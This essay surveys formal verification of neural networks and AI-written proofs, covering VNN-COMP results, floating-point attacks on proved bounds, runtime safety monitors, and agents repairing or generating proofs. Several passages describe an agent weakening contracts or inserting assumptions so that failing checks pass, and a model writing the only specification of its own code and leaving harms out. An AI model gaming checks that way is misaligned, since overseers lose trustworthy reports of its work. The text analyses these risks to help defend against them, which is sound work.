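*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. At that competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT took about two seconds or less for each of the first thirty on the list. Faster hardware explains part of the progress, and better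 bounds explain much of it.

### What the current tools can settle

VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses fifteen times as many for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

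These are some of its results from 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safety rules for advice to aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
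| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45 |

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 percent, but 1,182 of those answers were counterexamples rather than proofs of safety. For the traffic signs, no tool proved anything, and all 36 results were counterexamples. The tiny safeNLP networks account for nearly a third of the instances, and without them the share settled drops to 91 percent. Several image benchmarks leave out the pictures that a simple method could already prove, so the shares there are lower than they would be on ordinary pictures.

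SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives some idea of how much case splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but stops without splitting cases if neither settles the matter. It scored 46 percent, with 14 wrong answers.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tools did much better on it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply computed values by each other and use functions that straight lines enclose less tightly than ReLU. The size of the allowed change also matters, and some VGGNet-16 instances alter only one input value. In a benchmark for indoor robots, tools proved that 93 of 100 networks still recognise an object when the camera moves, but only for movements of around a hundredth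 of a millimetre.

Training a network for robustness can make proofs easier but reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. It classifies 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the answer is both correct and robust for 66 percent. For the corresponding network with ε = 8/255, these figures are 57 and 35 percent. Even for networks trained for robustness, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs timed out after 1,000 seconds.

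### Who checks the verifiers?

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although an AI coding tool had written it in two months.

Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored close to 200. ACT may have proved all 200, but the score can't show that, and ACT made ten mistakes on other benchmarks.

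One remedy is to test the tools on benchmarks with known answers. The competition's organisers turned 100 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks by the method above, and four tools got all 100 right. Another benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers planted where the usual searches miss them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, made eight mistakes on that benchmark's 60 instances. The better remedy is for the tool to write out a proof that a small program checks, as proof assistants do. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition.

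### When rounding breaks a proved bound

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Take a network with one unit:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For every x from 0 to 2, g(x) = x, so we can prove that g(1) = 1. But the usual 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so a real machine computes g(1) as 0. If a compiler rearranged the sum to subtract the two large numbers first, the answer would be 1 again. Two machines can therefore run the same network with the same weights and get different answers.

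Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but an attacker can look for inputs where rounding changes the network's output. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard did this in 2021, finding pictures that fooled networks even though a verifier had proved the networks robust around those pictures.

The competition's organisers had to deal with this too. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of one program calculates the output. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no verdict on such borderline cases holds for every implementation.

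A verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range includes the rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it runs on a graphics processor, where large networks normally run.

### From image classifiers to language models

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the competition's networks, which have at most "a few million parameters", with language models that have hundreds of billions. The first figure is too low, since VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, but a language model with 100 billion would still be more than 700 times larger. A more exact comparison isn't possible because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their current models.

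Verifiers can't yet handle the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has about as many parameters as VGGNet-16. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds for it one layer at a time. They constructed a separate set of possible values at each layer instead of following a set of inputs through the whole model, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Since the sets are separate, the results for the layers don't combine into a proof about GPT-2 as a whole.

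A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments also has about 10^47 possible prompts of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only run the model and read its answers may have to try every prompt, since any it skips could be the one that breaks the rule being checked. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs whose structure a tool can exploit, such as all texts that match a pattern.

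Ladner and Althoff use synonyms to define such a set. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each word in a sentence, they take the smallest convex region that contains the lists for all its synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion variants, and the regions cover all of them at once.

The drawback is that the regions also contain points that don't correspond to any words. This also affects safeNLP, which is about small classifiers for a chatbot, such as one that should recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot. The tools found a wrongly classified point in 662 of the 1,080 regions, but perhaps no sentence anyone could type would produce such a point. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that turns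 sentences into numbers.

### "Harmless" has no formula

Even a verifier that could check a model of any size in a second would need a property to check, and nobody has a formal statement of "harmless" or "honest". The dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous is useful to a nurse but may harm someone in despair, even if both type the same question. Honesty is harder still to define, because the definition would have to refer to what the model represents as true, and researchers don't agree on how to find that in the weights.

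Dolcetti and colleagues make the same point about generative models in general. They suggest reinterpreting robustness to mean that similar prompts must produce similar outputs. But a model that gives every prompt the same harmful answer would meet that requirement. One could also train a second network to classify texts as harmful, and prove that the first never produces a text the second flags. The second network would then be the specification, and the proof would not rule out harmful texts that it misclassifies.

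Some requirements for language models can be stated formally, such as "never output this password". Proving from the weights that a model meets such a requirement is hard because the model is so large. But a few lines of ordinary code that search each output for the password are much easier to prove correct.

Proving that a large neural network won't cause harm requires both a definition of harm and faster verifiers. Solving one of these problems wouldn't solve the other, so the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal needs progress on both wherever it relies on proofs about a network itself.

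### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Branch and bound does not use any knowledge of why a network works. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to use such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy, the share of all possible inputs it gets right.

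A model that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which is to give most of its attention to the largest number and copy that number to the output. The prover can check that each number attracts more attention than smaller ones, then assume the worst about how the other numbers affect the output. This takes far fewer steps, but it fails to count some inputs that the model gets right.

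Gross and his colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tried them on 151 trained models. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. A proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up. The problem would presumably get worse in larger models. The task was also unusually convenient, because "the largest number" can be defined by a formula.

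Later work studies real language models but proves much less about them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about what a part of GPT-2 or the much smaller BERT-tiny does with one sentence and extends them to a set of paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff examine the simplified networks that researchers train to stand in for a layer of a language model because their features are easier to interpret. Retraining one of GPT-2's stand-ins cut the proved limit on its error by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the most active when synonyms replaced words. Swapping in a synonym could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on those features.

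### A proved monitor around an unproved network

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and prove a small program that checks its commands. Suppose a network drives a robot towards a wall. The robot is d metres away and moves at speed v. Its greatest acceleration is a, its brakes slow it by at least b, and the monitor checks a command every T seconds. It lets the command through only if:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

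The first two terms on the right are the furthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If the condition fails, the monitor brakes.

The proof is an induction like the one for Hoare's division loop, with "the robot can still stop in time" as the invariant. When a command passes the check, the robot can still stop in time at the next check, even if it accelerates as hard as possible until then. When a command fails, the robot brakes at once, and the invariant guarantees that it stops in time. So if the robot can stop in time at the start, it never hits the wall, whatever the network's weights are.

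With v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the limit is about 11.4 metres. The monitor allows any action from the network at 12 metres, but at 11 metres it brakes, and the robot stops after travelling 10 metres.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The sensors have to measure distance and speed correctly, or within a known error that the formula includes. If another network estimates the distance from a camera picture, that network needs a proof of its own.
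- The brakes have to work as assumed. On ice, with b = 2, the robot needs 25 metres to stop and hits the wall.
- A safe fallback has to exist at every moment. A robot on the ground can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't.
- Every command has to pass through the monitor.
- People have to be able to express the danger in quantities that the monitor can measure.

The last condition excludes a chatbot's advice. The monitor also guarantees only safety, so a bad network may never get the robot anywhere.

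For complicated machines, nobody can write the formula by hand, so researchers train a small network to judge which states are safe and verify that network instead. The competition's cersyve benchmark uses networks of this kind with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for systems described by two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12 instances. Two tools settled all 80 instances of a related benchmark on the stability of a drone. That benchmark represents the drone's physics with a network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation does.

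### What would count as progress on scale

A larger network in the competition's tables would show little, as the comparison between VGGNet-16 and the vision transformers illustrates. More computing power wouldn't be enough either. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification over many processors with techniques that developers use for large language models. This helps when a model doesn't fit into one processor's memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases.

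A proof about all of GPT-2 would be much better evidence. The tool would have to follow a set of inputs through every layer and prove, for a good share of ordinary sentences, that no combination of synonyms changes the predicted next word. It would have to do this for the released model, without retraining it to make the proof easier. Many sentences would fail, since Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction in 21 percent of cases. A test of such a tool should therefore include sentences with known counterexamples, to catch a tool that accepts everything, and a separate program should check the proofs.

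The same team should then repeat the test on a model of the same design with ten times as many parameters. If the proofs take about ten times as long, the main obstacle to verifying today's largest models is money. If they take thousands of times as long, or the bounds become too loose to prove anything, GPT-2 was close to the largest model that this method can verify.

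## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

Language models can now write proofs about ordinary programs, though nobody can yet prove much about a large language model itself. A proof assistant's kernel checks these proofs like any others, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote them.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that human effort has always been the bottleneck in verification, and estimates that CompCert took about three person-years. *lf-lean*, a report by the software verification company Theorem, estimates that landmark projects achieved a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 39 person-years.

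*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles to formal verification besides cost: old languages such as COBOL may lack a mathematical definition and proof tools, and people may not adopt verified code once it exists. The share of effort that goes into proofs also varies by project. On SHOLIS it was about 7 percent, so proofs that took no effort would have saved little more than one of the project's 19 person-years. On seL4 they would have saved about 20 person-years.

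In mid-2025, models were still poor at writing proofs. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives results for Verina, a benchmark for writing code with proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks and good specifications for 51 percent, but completed only 3.6 percent of the proofs.

### Repairing old SPARK proofs

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to SPARK code for moving data between memory buffers. He had proved it correct seven years earlier, but a newer prover could no longer do so. He knew how to fix the proofs, by giving the solvers more time and adding assertions to guide them, but he expected this to take several days and kept postponing it.

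He gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proofs. With a few hints, the agent finished in about an hour. He then asked for proofs that needed less effort, and the agent cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Running the prover took most of the time.

This is a single success, reported by the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. It was also a favourable case, because the code was correct and already contained the contracts and much of the reasoning. Still, the result helps answer De Millo and his co-authors, who saw no reason to expect a proof to survive even a one-line change. Fragile proofs are much less of a problem if an agent can repair them in an hour.

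Easier proof repair brings a new risk. An agent that has to make failing checks disappear could weaken a postcondition or insert a `pragma Assume`, and GNATprove would report success. Ochem published his agent's changes, so other people can check whether it did this. A team that repairs proofs every week would do better to let agents edit assertions but not contracts, and to have a tool enforce the rule. When the program's purpose changes, the contract has to change too, and a person should approve the new contract.

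### A processor interpreter in half an hour

Ochem's agent started from contracts that a person had written. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, left the specifications to their agent as well. They asked it for a program that imitates a RISC-V processor by carrying out its 47 basic instructions. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, worked from the official manual. It planned the properties, wrote the functions and proofs in Rocq, and used a tool to translate the functions into C++. This took less than 30 minutes, and no person reviewed the work along the way.

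The Rocq text has 1,859 lines, about half of them specifications and proofs. The finished program passed 265 tests, also written by a language model, and did not crash during 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs.

One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to an address that the processor calculates by adding an offset to the value in a register. The offset is a 12-bit number and may be negative. The agent's specification requires the new address to be:

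jalr_target(read_reg(rs1) + sext_from 12 imm)

Here sext_from turns the 12 bits into a signed number, and jalr_target wraps the sum to 32 bits and makes it even. The agent's program calculates the address with the same two functions. If sext_from ignored the sign, an offset of −4, which the instruction stores as 4,092, would move the address 4,092 bytes forward instead of 4 back. The proof would still succeed, because the specification would contain the same mistake. Nothing suggests that the real function has this bug, but to rule it out, somebody has to read the function or compare it with an independent description of RISC-V.

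Fang and Xiong also assume that the translation into C++ is correct, although it replaces Rocq's unbounded integers with 64-bit ones.

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent didn't finish within 30 minutes. When the SMT solver ran out of time, the agent got no information about what was missing, so it tried one condition after another. In Rocq, the agent could see exactly what remained to be proved after a failed step. Fang and Xiong conclude that proof assistants suit agents better. The explanation is plausible, but they ran each system only once, and Ochem's agent did well with SMT solvers on code that already had good contracts.

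### Which lemmas still needed people

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people and AI divided the work. Their company, Runtime Verification, translated parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero into Lean for the Ethereum Foundation. Both are Rust projects that produce and check cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly.

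One function in Plonky3 calculates how many times to halve the data in a single round. It takes the smallest of up to three numbers: the most halvings allowed in a round, the number left until the data reaches its final size, and, if more input is due, the number left until then. In February 2026 Aleph, a prover from the start-up Logical Intelligence, proved two theorems about this function. The first is that the result never exceeds the allowed maximum, and the second is that it never exceeds the number left until the final size. Aleph found useful helper lemmas for both and identified an unnecessary precondition in the first.

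Across all their experiments, Klaus and colleagues saw the same division:

| AI provers usually managed | People had to do |
|---|---|
| Following the branches of a function, case by case | Finding loop invariants |
| Linear arithmetic, once somebody had named the right fact | Algebraic identities that link the code to its mathematical definition |
| Routine simplification of translated code | Choosing axioms for outside interfaces |
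| | Writing the specifications |

They acknowledge that two theorems and some informal experiments are very little data. Fang and Xiong's agent worked without people, but it needed few invariants because carrying out a single processor instruction involves few loops. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but the researcher still had to act as its "project manager".

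The two theorems about Plonky3 also show why somebody should read the statements. A function that always returns 0 satisfies both, although the data would then never shrink. The second theorem, as written in Lean, covers only the case where no more input is due. The Rust function is also correct when more input is due, but that theorem doesn't prove it.

The pipeline also had maintenance problems, because its tools didn't keep to the same version of Lean.

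### From 239 fuzz tests to proofs

The largest of these projects by far appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that receives arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library, for instance as a picture to decode.

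Claude turned such tests into specifications for all inputs up to a limit. They have roughly this form:

*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points. They total 180 million lines, according to the journalist Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point. Rocq checked the proofs.

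This approach avoids two of the usual difficulties. The tests already existed, so nobody had to work out from scratch what an image decoder should do. The proofs apply to the compiled RISC-V machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

Claude also found bugs that fuzzers had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine lists several. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions a fuzzer would hardly ever try. In another, a counter drops below zero during decompression, and the program may then write outside its memory. Claude also fixed bugs and proved the corrected versions.

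Anthropic itself points out, RBC-Ukraine reports, that verified software isn't free of all bugs. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs have to be single-threaded and statically linked (with all their library code built in), and they run on a model of Linux. These limits matter in practice:

- Most phones and personal computers don't have RISC-V processors. Their copies of the libraries consist of different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. (The bug fixes help everyone.)
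- Most of what the specification asks for resembles SPARK's Silver level. Unless the test contains further assertions, a decoder that ignores the picture and exits immediately also meets it.
- A fuzz test calls only some of a library's functions, in a certain order. A program that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

No person will read 180 million lines of proof, and nobody has to if Rocq's kernel is sound, the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate, and the 239 specifications are right. Since Claude has also found proofs of False in Rocq, a second independent checker would be worth having.

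Anthropic sells Claude, and Theorem's business is verification, so both benefit from the claim that proof has become affordable. Outsiders who have the proofs can check them by running Rocq, but checking the cost claim requires figures for computing and staff time. Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make verification much cheaper, according to RBC-Ukraine.

### Twenty-one bugs and the missing rule

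Nearly every program should run without crashing, but most other rules for correct behavior are specific to one program and often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examined how well a model can find violations of such rules.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment, which used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix. In half the trials, it also received the rule that the code broke. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input for which the old and corrected programs gave different results. Each method had three runs per bug.

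| Method | Found from the code alone | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (following the program's paths with a solver) | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

With informal proofs, the rule made the difference for 13 bugs. If the rule had no effect, the chance of 13 changes in the same direction would be about 1 in 8,192, the same as flipping 13 heads in a row. The researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

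A specification is largely a list of such rules. If an agent infers only 8 of 21, its proofs may all succeed because they don't cover the 13 it missed. An agent that works only from the source code may also mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write the bug into the specification. The result suggests that writing specifications will remain hard even after it becomes easy to prove that code meets them.

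But it can't settle the matter. Even for bugs like these, 8 successes in 21 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The model also received the very rule that the code broke, which is an unusually strong hint. A person writing a full specification may have to consider hundreds of rules without knowing which ones the code breaks.

The arguments were informal, so no kernel checked them. The score depended on finding one bad input, whereas a formal proof has to show there are none.

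Some of the bugs may have been in some models' training data. When asked about the bugs without being shown the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that were public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recalled by any model. In code review without the rule, the newer Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve, so memory may explain part of its score but probably not all of it. Models have also improved quickly. In the same test, Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Opus 4.5 found five, so the gap between the two columns may soon shrink.

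Informal proofs have already helped find new bugs. Help Net Security reports that they revealed more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can run safely inside the kernel. They also showed that the Rust compiler could accept supposedly safe code that reads freed memory. The Rust bug matters for some of the proofs described above because Aeneas relies on the compiler's memory checks when it translates code into Lean.

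### The bet on cheap proofs

Several start-ups, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, are betting that AI can verify much of the world's software, Metz reports in *The New York Times*. Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth who helped prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, points to recent successes in mathematics and says the same methods can work for software. De Moura was similarly optimistic when he presented lean-zip. All of them would benefit if AI-written proofs succeed, since the start-ups need customers and Lean would gain users.

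Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof after running its checker.

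Metz notes that before software can be proved correct, somebody has to write the specification, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries before anyone proved it.

Theorem writes one specification for a whole class of tasks. For example, code translated from one language to another should mean the same as the original, whatever the original does. Theorem tried this on a Rocq textbook. Models translated its 1,276 statements into Lean and wrote proofs that the meaning was unchanged. They completed 97 percent without help. Six very difficult statements held up the rest, and people solved those six in about 15 hours.

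Theorem estimates that people alone would have needed 2.75 person-years, so it claims a 350-fold speed-up. That figure is the ratio of the company's own estimate to the time spent on the six statements. It doesn't seem to include the work of designing the general specification, which needed the most thought. The usual definition of "equivalent" for types would have treated any two true statements as equivalent, so "True" would have been a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem noticed this and used a stricter definition. Otherwise, the mistake would have affected every translation of a theorem.

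This approach looks promising for translating, speeding up or reorganising existing code, where the old program can serve as the specification. It doesn't help with software written from scratch, such as a new payroll system, and it preserves any bugs in the old program.

Writing specifications can also reveal mistakes that no proof search would find on its own. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the team behind the Monad blockchain modelled a planned rule about account balances in Rocq, working from a design document, and found the first bug within a few weeks, before anyone had written the code. An agent might have found it too, but somebody still had to decide which property the design was meant to guarantee.

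AI also makes it practical to take on projects whose proofs people would not have written by hand. A researcher writing for zkSecurity has agents write RISC-V assembly code directly and prove it correct in Lean. He had wanted to try this for about ten years, but the manual work had put him off.

### Proving the code and proving the model

A proof about a program guarantees nothing about the model that wrote it, including the model's advice and the next program it writes. If a sound checker accepts a proof that an image library never crashes, the library never crashes, even if the model was trying to cause harm. But the library may still send every picture to a stranger unless the specification forbids it. If the same model writes the specification, it can choose what to leave out, so people who don't trust a model should not let it write the only specification of its own code.

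Researchers can prove some facts about very large models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which model produced a given reply. It works for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and a customer can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. The system needs roughly 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use. This is feasible at that scale because the proof only has to show that a particular calculation took place. It doesn't show that the reply is true or harmless, because that would require a kind of specification nobody has.

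The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three agree. They still ask people to go through the Lean statements by hand, and they provide a tool to help.

### How to measure the change

To test the claim about cost, teams outside the AI companies could use agents to verify about ten programs in daily use and keep records for two years. They would track the hours people spend on specifications and review, the computing bill, the time needed to repair proofs after each update, and how often a repair changes a contract. If the total came close to the price of thorough testing, cost would no longer be a good reason to go without proofs. If the proofs became almost free but people worked nearly as many hours as before, the expense would have moved to the specifications.

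A separate experiment would be needed to test whether agents can write those specifications. Programmers would prepare about 100 wrong versions of new programs that no model could have seen in training. Each version would break one rule that users rely on but that the code doesn't state. Experts, agents, and agents with expert reviewers would then write specifications from the same description of what customers want, without seeing the wrong versions or knowing which rules they break. Each specification would be scored by the share of wrong versions it rules out while still accepting the correct program.

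A hundred versions would distinguish a score of 40 percent from one of 60 percent fairly reliably. If agents matched the experts, it would matter much less that nobody reads their specifications. If they stayed near 8 in 21, making proofs easier to write would mostly produce more programs with valid proofs of incomplete specifications.
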